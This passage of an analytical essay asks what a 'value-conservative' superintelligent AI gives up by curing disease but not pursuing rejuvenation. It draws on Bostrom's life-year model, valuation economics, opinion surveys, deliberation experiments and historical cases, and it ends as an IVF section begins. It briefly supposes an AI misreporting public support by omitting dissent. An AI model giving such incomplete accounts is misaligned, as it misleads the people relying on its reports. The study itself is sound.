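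Fourteen hundred years is an average, and at a constant risk of death, half of people would die within about 970 years and a fifth would live more than 2,250. Bostrom calls the estimate conservative because most deaths among young adults have external causes, such as accidents, which superintelligence could also reduce.

His third figure is 60 years, for a future in which AI improves medicine but ageing continues. By the eight-year rule, a gain of 20 years would require removing about 82% of deaths at every age. That is somewhat more than would be removed by curing all the major diseases in the 1990 study, so 60 years is a fairly generous estimate of what disease-curing medicine could do by itself. People who are already old would gain less. Removing three-quarters of deaths would give an 80-year-old the death rate of a 64-year-old, which is a large benefit but far smaller than returning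 to the death rate of a 20-year-old.

Bostrom measures these gains by asking what risk of universal death would cancel them. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise gives them 1,400 years, it raises average life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

With 60 years in place of 1,400, the limit falls from 97% to 33% (1 − 40/60). This drop shows how much of the promised benefit depends on overcoming ageing. Bostrom told a commenter that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk. He leaves out how people feel about risk and everyone who might be born later.

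### What remains without rejuvenation

Bostrom's figures imply that an AI that cured disease but left ageing alone would deliver about 1.5% of the possible gain in years of life, though he does not calculate this share himself. The full gain is 1,400 − 40, or 1,360 years per person, while curing disease alone gains 60 − 40, or 20 years.

That percentage treats a year of life in the thirtieth century as equal to next year. Many people care less about benefits that come later, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom's middle rate is 3% a year. He applies it to pure impatience, since his model already includes the chance of dying in the meantime. If a person has a constant yearly death rate *m* and discounts the future at a rate *ρ*, the discounted number of years left is

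$$\frac{1}{m+\rho}$$

With 40 years left, *m* is 1/40, or 0.025, and the total is 1/0.055, or 18.2 discounted years. The table shows the same calculation for the other lifespans and for the lifespan of 150 years that Amodei expects, which would leave a 30-year-old with 120 years.

| Future | Years left | Discounted years at 3% | Share of full gain, undiscounted | Share of full gain at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
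| No superintelligence | 40 | 18.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Diseases cured, ageing continues | 60 | 21.4 | 1.5% | 23% |
| Lifespan of about 150 | 120 | 26.1 | 5.9% | 55% |
| Full rejuvenation | 1,400 | 32.6 | 100% | 100% |

At a 3% annual discount rate, curing disease gains 3.2 of a possible 14.4 discounted years, or about 23%. The share is much larger because a year of life a century from now counts for only 5% of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years add almost nothing. The risks that would cancel the gains also fall, to about 44% with rejuvenation and 15% without it.

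The choice between 1.5% and 23% depends on a disputed value judgment. Some philosophers think a person has no reason to care less about a year of her own life merely because it comes later. Someone who agrees will think a value-conservative AI gives up nearly all the possible life-years, while a more impatient person will think it gives up about three-quarters of them. The AI would therefore have to take a position on this dispute to calculate how much it gives up.

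The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on where the AI sets the limit. If people accepted lifespans up to 150 but no longer, an impatient person would still get more than half of the full gain.

This arithmetic wrongly assumes a constant death rate of one in 40, which would mean that 2.5% of people die every year. Bostrom puts deaths at about 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, not at a steady rate starting today. If everyone instead died exactly 40 years from now without AI and exactly 60 years from now with AI that cured diseases, the cures would deliver 4.5 of 9.3 possible years at a 3% discount rate, or 49%. Real lifetimes vary less than a constant rate implies but more than this, so the best estimate from Bostrom's inputs lies between 23%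 and 49%.

Commenters called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. If he had chosen a billion years, curing disease would have delivered practically none of the undiscounted gain. Its share of the discounted gain would have fallen only from 23% to 21%, because at a 3% discount rate even an endless life amounts to 33.3 discounted years.

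People may also value each extra year less the more years they have. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. He models this with a curve whose steepness, 0.26, comes from health economics. Applied to the same totals, the curve raises the undiscounted share from 1.5% to 2.7% and the discounted share from 23% to 24%, a much smaller effect than that of discounting.

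### If the decision is only postponed

All these shares are for the case where the AI abstains and people never get rejuvenation. But abstaining may only delay it. Suppose the AI cures diseases at once, and people approve rejuvenation after debating it for ten years. In Bostrom's model, 15% of the people alive now would die during the debate, even with the cures. The rest would get their 1,400 years, so about 85% of the undiscounted gain would remain, or 71% at a 3% discount rate.

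The true loss is probably smaller, because Bostrom's constant rate exaggerates how many people will die soon. At 62 million deaths a year, about 620 million people, or 8% of those now alive, would die during a ten-year debate. This figure doesn't account for anyone the cures would save. It is still more than the population of the European Union. Most of those who died would be old or sick, the people with the strongest personal reason to want a quick answer.

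On these assumptions, a ten-year debate loses 8% to 29% of the gain and a permanent refusal loses 51% to 98.5%, so how long people take to decide matters more than the fact that they are the ones deciding.

### What a longer life is worth in money

Life-years don't measure wealth, the other large benefit that people mostly agree on. Economists compare the two by looking at how much extra pay people accept for a small added risk of death. If workers take a job with an extra one-in-10,000 yearly chance of dying for another $1,000 a year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for each extra expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Spread over 40 years, it comes to $250,000 for each year of life.

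With this method, Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that the rise in life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million to the average American in 2000. Gains since 1970 had added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth, equal to about half of GDP. A further 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. A cure would therefore be worth several years of national output, though it would add only a little over three years to life expectancy. People's willingness to pay so much for such small gains is evidence against the view that an AI that only cures diseases would be nearly useless.

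Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging*, estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. They found that slowing ageing could bring larger gains than eradicating any single disease. People cured of one disease can still get the others, while slower ageing delays all of them and keeps people healthy for longer.

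Scott and his colleagues also found that, at present, making people's later years healthier is worth more than making life longer. Because hardly anyone objects to being healthy at 80, this favours a value-conservative AI, as long as it does not refuse every treatment that might also slow ageing.

All these calculations extrapolate from small risks to very large changes. The extra pay a worker requires to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death is weak evidence of what 1,000 extra years are worth to her. The method also assigns a higher value to a rich person's life-year than to a poor person's, because the rich can pay more to avoid danger. Many people would reject that as a guide to how much good a treatment does.

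### Why wealth cannot replace years

Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises the result, the answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If the AI also reduces ordinary mortality, society should tolerate much more risk. Robert Hall and Jones (2007) give the reason. As people grow richer, another dollar adds less to their lives, but another year of life keeps most of its value, so they spend a growing share of their income on health.

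A small model shows how strong this effect can be. Let *c* be a person's consumption compared with today, and let *u* be the worth of a year lived at that level. At $250,000 for a year of life and about $42,000 of yearly consumption, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. Two simple curves fit that starting point:

$$u = 7 - \frac{1}{c} \qquad \text{or} \qquad u = 6 + \ln c$$

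Both curves value a year of life at 6 at today's level of consumption. On the first curve, no amount of wealth can raise that value above 7, an improvement of less than 17%. For someone with 40 years left, unlimited wealth is worth about 6.7 extra years at today's living standard. Curing the major diseases is worth 20 years, three times as much. On the second curve, increasing consumption a thousandfold raises the value of a year to 12.9, which is worth about 46 extra years to the same person. On either curve, the wealth that an AI could provide without controversy is worth far less than 1,360 extra years, unless people discount the future.

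If they do discount it, wealth makes a large difference to the share that a cautious AI can deliver, because wealth improves the years that people would live anyway. The next table assumes that the AI immediately brings the same improvement in living standards with or without rejuvenation. Its last column uses Bostrom's most optimistic assumption, a life ten times as good as today's.

| Discount rate | Life no better than now | Thousandfold growth, first curve | Thousandfold growth, second curve | Life ten times as good |
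|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 23% | 34% | 54% | 64% |

Someone who discounts the future at 3% and expects great wealth to make life much better could conclude that an AI that does nothing about ageing would still deliver most of the benefit, but someone who doesn't discount would put the share at 4% at most.

The shares at 3% are probably a little too high. Rejuvenation would restore health as well as lengthen life, so it should also make life better. The share at 3% would be 53% if curing disease and rejuvenation each made life twice as good, but 31% if rejuvenation made it three times as good. Many people alive today might also die before thousandfold growth arrived.

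### Objections to Bostrom's figures

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive now, and for judging what is good for them by their well-being rather than by what they want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström also faults Bostrom's paper for leaving out consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

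If Häggström is right about what people want, most people would value 1,360 extra years far less than one might expect from the number, and an AI that leaves people alone gives up less benefit. But his guess about the average person isn't based on a survey. People might also refuse the gamble because they fear the catastrophe or care about their grandchildren, and still want the longer life if it came without the risk.

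Bostrom replied to several similar objections in the online discussion of his paper. He said that a view counting only existing people was not one he would endorse as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out by itself. He agreed that people care about their children's lives as well as their own, which favours waiting, but pointed out that they also care about their parents, who have less time left.

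Another commenter wrote that humanity gives extreme longevity no priority, and asked which version of the model applies to people who assign it basically no value. The version with 60 years applies, because people who place no value on rejuvenation lose nothing by forgoing it.

Bostrom's paper discusses a similar view, which he calls "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that age makes a person only a little better off. If so, cures for the diseases that kill people in middle age would deliver almost all the gain in life-years. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness, pain and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that sick old people value their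 lives, but little evidence of how they would feel at 900.

Bostrom's figures also assume that everyone gets the longer life. One commenter asked what would happen if only billionaires did. If about 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would rise only from 40 to about 40.0005. Bostrom considers how the old, the sick and the poor would fare under different launch dates, but leaves other questions of distribution outside the paper's scope.

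Unequal access also reduces what a cautious AI gives up. Suppose that cures for the major diseases reach everyone and rejuvenation reaches one person in ten. The average gain is then 154 years, and the cures provide 20 of them. That is 13% of the gain, compared with 1.5% if everyone got rejuvenation. It is hard to predict whether rejuvenation would stay that scarce. Drugs often become cheap once their patents expire, but treatments that need a skilled clinic often stay expensive.

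A commenter who writes as DaystarEld objected that Bostrom's paper never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to greatly extend life without superintelligence. The paper does model what would follow if death rates fell anyway, but gives no probability that they will. This omission inflates the estimated benefit of superintelligence. If there were a 25% chance of rejuvenation without it, the average person would expect to live 380 more years instead of 40, and the level of risk that would cancel the gain from superintelligence would fall from 97% to 73%.

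Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI might speed it up even without reaching full superintelligence. In that case, a value-conservative AI might contribute to rejuvenation without ever working on it, because its research on cancer, arthritis and dementia would teach scientists a great deal about why bodies decay. People who wanted longer lives could then use that knowledge to develop the treatments themselves, so the AI's refusal would delay the benefit but not eliminate it.

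## What people agree on in surveys and deliberation experiments

Estimates of the downside of caution depend heavily on whether people want the extra years that rejuvenation might bring. Pollsters have asked people whether they want those years, which jobs they would give an AI, and what they think of enhancement. A few researchers have also tested whether the views of people who disagree become closer after a discussion.

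### Which jobs people would give an AI

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. It found that 74% wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather and 66% in developing new medicines, while 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). The table gives the percentages for ten tasks, from Pew's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025). About 2,500 people answered about each task.

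| Task | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Searching for benefit fraud | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| Developing new medicines | 31 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Identifying crime suspects | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 | 18 |
| Selecting jurors | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
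| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 | 15 |
| Advising people about their faith | 3 | 8 | 73 | 16 |

The order roughly matches what a value-conservative AI would do. Tasks whose results almost everyone wants are near the top, and questions that people answer from their own convictions are near the bottom. But 12% of Americans would keep AI out of weather forecasting, presumably because they distrust AI, since hardly anyone opposes accurate forecasts. Some of the 18% who want no AI in drug development probably distrust it too, so the answers reflect both distrust of AI and disagreement about values.

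Even the popular tasks fall well short of consensus. For each of the ten, fewer than 80% of Americans wanted AI to have a role. Excluding people who were unsure, support rises to 86% for weather forecasting and 79% for new medicines.

Support for AI in drug development also rises with education, from 52% of people with a high school diploma or less to 85% of those with a postgraduate degree. Information might close this gap if less educated people know less about how AI is used in research. But people with less money may have good reason to expect less from new medicines, and information might not change that. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 55% of upper-income adults but only a quarter of lower-income adults expected AI in diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health.

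### Who makes the final decision

Many Americans accept AI in medicine but want a person to check its work. Yam and colleagues found that 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, though two-thirds of those wanted a human to do a final review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI involvement and only 5% would let it decide alone. Doctor and patient both want an accurate translation, but the patient and the insurer have opposing financial interests in a claim.

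People were also wary where doctor and patient want the same thing. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that about 60% were uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. They split almost evenly on whether it would lead to better health (37%) or worse (36%). 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI was making a diagnosis, and 63% wanted more say over its use in their care.

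People agree that a doctor should find a tumour, so a patient who wants a radiologist to check an AI's reading of a scan is worried about mistakes. If people insist on that check for every scan, AI will deliver the benefits of uncontested medicine more slowly, even if it avoids disputes about values. Hospitals would face that delay with any AI, so estimates of how much benefit a value-conservative AI gives up should not include it.

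General opinion of AI has become more negative. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* reports that, in a February 2026 survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at the right pace, while 16% were unsure. An Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found a similar share for "too fast" (64%) but larger shares for "too slow" (8%) and "about right" (27%). The AP-NORC figures leave almost no room for unsure answers, so some people without an opinion may have been counted in the other groups.

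CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that American adults wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, in a September 2026 poll of 2,051 people. Most thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. In a June 2025 Pew survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that only 21% were highly concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, while 51% were highly concerned that people would become worse at doing things for themselves. Pew did not tell respondents how many people might die if a cure were delayed, and some might have answered differently if it had.

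Political loyalties can change these attitudes quickly. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the change came from conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. People's basic values seldom change that much in three years, so an AI that treated such figures as evidence of contested values would have to revise its limits every few years.

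### Who wants to live to 120

In spring 2013, Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults by telephone about treatments that would "slow the aging process" and add decades to the average life, so that people typically lived to at least 120. Pew's *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports that 56% would not want such treatments for themselves, 38% would, and 51% thought they would be bad for society.

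Other surveys have asked similar questions. In *Who wants to live forever?*, Barnett and Helphrey (2021) asked 911 American adults, nearly two-thirds of them psychology students, whether they would take "a pill that enabled you to live forever at your current age". Donner and colleagues asked Americans to choose among living to 85, to 120, to 150 or without limit, first with a guarantee of good health and then without one. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of research on longevity treatments, gives their main results.

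Two recent surveys had sponsors with an interest in the topic. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives (A4LI), an advocacy group, published Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), based on 755 registered voters who answered by text message or landline. National Geographic commissioned a survey of 1,000 adults to accompany a cover story on longevity research, and McKeever's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (2026) reported the results in August. FINN Partners, a public relations company, ran the National Geographic survey and matched its sample to the national population by age, gender and region.

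| Survey | What people considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2013 | Treatment to live to at least 120 | 38% would want it |
| Barnett and Helphrey, 2021 | A pill to live forever at their current age | 33% would take it, 42% would not |
| Donner and colleagues | How long to live, with good health guaranteed | 80% chose 120 or more |
| Donner and colleagues | How long to live, with no guarantee | 65% chose 85 |
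| Public Policy Polling, 2025 | How long to live in good health | 17% chose over 100 |
| McKeever, 2026 | Pausing their biological age at a chosen year | 61% would do it |

Health explains part of the variation in how long people want to live. In Donner's main survey, a clear majority chose 85, but with good health guaranteed, a larger majority chose 120 or beyond. The effect was much smaller when the same researchers repeated the question with 1,500 people on Google Surveys, where 74% wanted to reach 120 with the guarantee and 57% without it.

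Both questions assumed good health, but they offered different answer choices, which probably explain much of the gap between 80% and 17%. Someone who hoped to reach 95 had to pick 85 or 120 in Donner's survey, while Public Policy Polling offered a band from 90 to 100. When Pew Research Center (2025) let 8,750 adults type in any age up to 200, 63% gave an age below 100.

Almost twice as many people wanted National Geographic's pause in ageing as wanted Barnett and Helphrey's pill for living forever. The two offers are nearly the same, since someone who stops ageing could live for an extremely long time. The word "forever" may make people think of death and boredom, as in Williams's argument about Elina Makropulos, whereas pausing sounds like keeping a good body. People could also choose the age at which they paused, which matters to both a 19-year-old student and an 85-year-old woman.

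Public Policy Polling's questions probably raised support for longevity research. It told voters that Americans had gained about 25 years of life since 1920, then asked whether lifespans should keep increasing, and 76% said yes. It then described cellular ageing as "the root cause of 9 of the 10 leading causes of death" and asked about research to treat it, which 80% supported. Only 9% of National Geographic's respondents saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. Support is much wider when people think about the diseases than when they think about ageing itself.

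*The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on an advocacy site, reports that over 60% of respondents to a YouGov survey wanted radical life extension, but cautions that the figure can't be compared directly with the 38% found in 2013 because the questions were worded differently. Its author's own survey of longevity news readers found 80% support.

Taken together, these surveys suggest that most Americans want a longer life if it is healthy, but many do not want one far longer than usual. An AI that relied on only one of the surveys could treat longer life as a shared goal or as something most people reject, depending on the survey.

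### What people would let others have

People were often wrong about what others wanted. In 2013, 38% of Americans wanted the treatment for themselves, but 68% thought that most people would want it. An AI that predicted people's wishes, as Christiano proposed, would have misjudged what the majority wanted if it had relied on people's beliefs about each other.

Some people who would refuse the treatments still thought others should be able to get them. Pew Research Center found that 79% of Americans thought everyone who wanted the treatments should have access, while 51% thought the treatments would be bad for society, so at least 30% must have held both views. Some of them may have meant only that access should not be limited to the rich, as two-thirds of people expected it would be. Even so, people may agree more easily on who should be allowed to choose a longer life than on whether a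 longer life is good.

In 2013, 54% of Americans had heard nothing about life extension before the interview. Of these, 56% called it bad for society and 38% called it good. People who had heard at least a little split 47% to 46%. Information may have made some of them more favourable, or people who like the idea may be more likely to read about it. Either way, the better-informed group was still divided, so the disagreement is probably about more than missing facts.

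To apply these figures to Bostrom's life-year model from the previous section, suppose the 38% who wanted treatment would gain the full 1,360 extra years, and everyone else would value only the 20 years that curing disease provides. The average gain is then 529 years, and cures supply 3.8% of it, compared with 1.5% if everybody wanted rejuvenation. At a 3% discount rate, the share from cures rises from 23% to 43%. So even if most people refuse rejuvenation, an AI that avoids it could give up most of the total gain, because the people who want it stand to gain so much. The calculation assumes that everyone who wanted to reach 120 would also want to reach 1,400, which surely overstates the demand for very long lives.

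Hypothetical answers may also be poor guides to what people would do. A healthy 30-year-old who says she wouldn't want to live to 120 has never been old, and she might choose differently at 79 if a safe drug were available. One reason to expect this is that the hospital patients would give up hardly any of their remaining time in exchange for better health. However, in 2013 people over 50 were somewhat less likely than younger adults to want the treatments.

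### Treating people and improving them

Survey respondents distinguish fairly firmly between treatment and enhancement, though philosophers find the line hard to draw. *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used* (Funk and Hefferon, 2018) reported another Pew survey, in which about 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious condition present at birth, and 60% to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 19% thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. When the question said that developing gene editing would involve testing on human embryos, 65% thought it would take the technology too far. A large majority therefore supported the goal of curing disease, but a large majority also objected to one of the means.

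Support for brain implants also depended on their purpose. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022) found that 56% of Americans thought widespread use of computer chips in the brain to process information faster would be a bad idea for society, and 13% a good one. But about three-quarters favoured implants that would let paralysed people move.

An AI could use these results as a rough guide to where most people stop agreeing, even without a definition of disease. It would still have to decide what to do about the preventive middle case, where 60% approve and more than a third do not. Slowing ageing falls into this category.

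### Other countries

Most of these surveys are American, and Americans are unusually concerned about AI. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that half of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16% in South Korea. People in different countries would therefore allow the same AI to do quite different things.

Survey questions about ageing get the most agreement when they are vaguest. In *Healthy aging and geroscience*, Piau and Vellas (2026) report that 84% of 12,078 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium and the Netherlands wanted "ageing well" to become a major national priority. One of the two authors has a post at Clariane, which runs care homes. It is hard to imagine anyone opposing ageing well, and the phrase does not commit anyone to a drug, a budget or a number of years.

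Answers vary more when people have to name an age. NIM, a German market-research institute, surveyed people in Germany, the United States, France, Sweden and Japan. In every country but Japan, people wanted to live longer than their life expectancy, most of all in the United States. The Japanese, whose life expectancy is among the highest in the world, wanted fewer years than they could already expect.

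In other countries, too, people's acceptance of slowing ageing depends on the method. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, a study of attitudes in Singapore, cites a survey of 178 Dutch adults, mostly women, that found high acceptance of exercise and food supplements as ways to slow ageing but low acceptance of the drugs metformin and rapamycin. In an Australian survey of about 600 people, 65% supported longevity research but only about 35% would use its results. That suggests many people would accept AI doing this research even if they didn't want to use the results themselves.

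*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes a small, unpublished British study in which 198 people chose between imaginary worlds. Offered a world of 2 million people who each live for 100 years or one of 64 million who each live for 75, 69% preferred the smaller population. The larger one contains 24 times as many life-years, so most respondents were not trying to maximise the total. Their preference for longer lives began to weaken at around 150 years, the lifespan Amodei predicts. If others share these attitudes, adding up life-years overstates what people think they would lose if an AI did not pursue extreme longevity.

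### Agreeing on a goal and not on its price

Surveys seldom ask people to accept trade-offs for what they say they want, and agreement shrinks when they do. Public Policy Polling found 80% support for research on cellular ageing. But when it asked voters whether longevity medicine should become the main focus of the National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States, 32% said yes, 32% said no and 36% were unsure. A bill that would favour such research, speed up drug approval and offer tax deductions for preventive health had 38% support.

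McKeever also found that people disagree about which personal and public costs to accept for longer lives. A third of Americans would give up alcohol for ten more healthy years, but only 16% would delay retirement. To extend lifespans past 120, 20% would accept higher taxes, 20% stricter limits on having children, and 13% smaller pensions, while a quarter would accept no trade-off. About 62% thought governments should not fund longevity research until everyone has basic healthcare. These people may not oppose longer life and may just want other things first.

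This limits how much an AI can conclude from broad approval of a goal. Disputes over who pays can often wait until a drug exists, but if developing it needs public money, people have to agree on how much to spend before the AI can start. An AI that reported 80% support and left out the 32% would mislead its users about what people had approved.

Most polls also record which side people are on but little about how much they care. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal also weighs how strong and clear preferences are, so it could give the 3% of voters who strongly opposed research on cellular ageing more weight than their numbers alone would. It could do the same for people who reject embryo research as the killing of children.

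### Whether disagreement shrinks when people talk

Polls record what people think before they have discussed a question. A value-conservative AI that hands a decision back to people relies on them to improve on their first answers.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested whether an AI system could help small groups find agreement on political questions. The system, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can produce agreement. Each group member privately writes an opinion on a question. One AI model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The members rank the most promising drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes a revised statement for them to judge.

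The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain and covered subjects such as immigration, the minimum wage and Brexit. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Outside judges also thought the machine's statements were clearer and better argued than the mediators'. The statements did not simply repeat the majority's opinion.

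A 56% preference is a modest advantage, and people can agree with a statement without committing to a policy. Both sides in the ICD-11 dispute could accept the same wording without agreeing about ageing. A skilled mediator can find such wording for many disputes, but more general wording resolves less of the disagreement.

Agreement in a small group is also weak evidence of agreement across a country. If 30% of the population rejects a statement, a random group of five people will contain no dissenter about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). An AI that took unanimity in one such group as national consensus would often be wrong.

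The researchers measured the change in opinion only around the discussion itself, so we don't know whether it would last through a year of ordinary arguments with friends and relatives. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer follow-up of an experiment without an AI mediator. In 2019, more than 500 randomly chosen American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues. About a year later, their voting intentions and actual votes still differed from those of a control group, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement. This is good evidence that deliberation can change people durably, but more engaged people don't necessarily agree more.

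Conversations with AI can have lasting effects on factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed their evidence for it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. The chatbot could point to facts that the believers had missed, which would not help people who disagree only about values.

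In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to a dispute about values. They paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat, and in some chats an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase messages. People who received the suggestions had better conversations and became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but their opinions on gun policy did not change. If disputes over lifespan or enhancement are similar, discussion could make a compromise easier to reach without producing the agreement that would let a value-conservative AI act on its own.

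In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Most proposals won wide agreement, though the voters fell into two groups with different outlooks. The organisers dropped rules that lacked broad support, so most people could accept the final set, but it left out the points in dispute.

OpenAI consulted the public in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies to requests on sensitive subjects, and OpenAI compared their preferences with its rules. *Collective alignment* reports that people largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI itself decided which of their objections to accept, and it changed some of the disputed passages and kept others. The participants were judging a chatbot's replies,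 which is a much narrower task than deciding how long people should live.

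## Past technologies whose benefits were disputed

Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Once a technology exists, people have to pay for it, ban it, ration it or use it, and historians can later study what they lost while they argued. This section compares seven technologies from medicine and farming that each promised a large benefit and started a real dispute.

### Smallpox

Before WHO stepped up its eradication campaign in the late 1960s, smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year, according to a case study from Jones & Bartlett Learning. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. If deaths had continued at the old rate, another 70 to 90 million people would have died of it by now.

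Almost nobody wanted to keep smallpox, but people disputed how to eradicate it. Between 1973 and 1975, American epidemiologists working for WHO in South Asia intimidated local health officials, and some campaign workers vaccinated people against their will. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* calls such coercion uncommon, but describes a 1975 case in the Indian state of Bihar in which health officials arrived at a tribal person's house with police.

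The smallpox campaign in India went ahead while people still disagreed about whether this was acceptable. India's last case came in May 1975, thirteen years after the national programme began. Lack of money held the campaign back more than the dispute did. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, a history of the WHO programme, reports that staff often had only enough money for the next few months.

The coercion in the smallpox campaign left resentment, which may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns. This effect is hard to isolate because India was running a coercive family planning programme in the same years. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* reports that smallpox workers often met people who already distrusted officials because of that programme. Less disputed methods were available, such as hiring local people and vaccinating when labourers were at home. An AI planning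 the campaign could have chosen them, though the work would have taken somewhat longer in the few countries where the disease survived.

Decades after smallpox was eradicated, people still disagree about whether laboratories should keep their remaining stocks of the virus, which terrorists might use. This dispute is about consequences, and it has not deprived anyone of the benefit of eradication.

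### The Green Revolution

In the 1960s, plant breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines and at a sister centre for wheat and maize in Mexico developed varieties that yielded much more grain. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, estimated how much difference these varieties made. Breeders released improved varieties of different crops in different years, so the economists could compare crops that already had them with crops that did not, across 90 developing countries. They then used each country's earlier mix of crops to estimate how much it stood to gain. A country that traditionally grew wheat and rice gained more than one that relied on cassava.

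By this method, the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010. Had they arrived ten years later, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the total loss by then would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Had they never arrived, income might have been only half as high, though Gollin and his colleagues warn that this figure is very uncertain and rests on a somewhat implausible assumption. If both figures are right, a ten-year delay would have reduced income about a third as much as never having the varieties.

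People disagreed about the Green Revolution mainly over how the benefits were shared and what its side effects were. Regions that grew irrigated rice and wheat gained quickly, while places that depended on cassava or sorghum got improved varieties later and benefited less from them. Critics also pointed to the fertiliser, pesticide and water the new crops needed. Some feared that more profitable farming would lead farmers to clear forests, but Gollin and colleagues found that the new varieties tended to reduce the amount of farmland.

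The benefits came before these arguments ended. The institutes put their varieties in the public domain, and farmers passed seed to one another, so nobody could easily withhold it. The $83 trillion is therefore an estimate of what a delay would have cost.

Even a careful estimate like this one raises a contested question about values. A ten-year delay would have left the developing world with 223 million more people by 2010, because higher yields lowered birth rates. Someone who holds the total view in population ethics would count those extra lives as a benefit of the delay.

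### In vitro fertilisation

Louise Brown, born in England in July 1978, was the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. More than 12 million IVF children have been born since.

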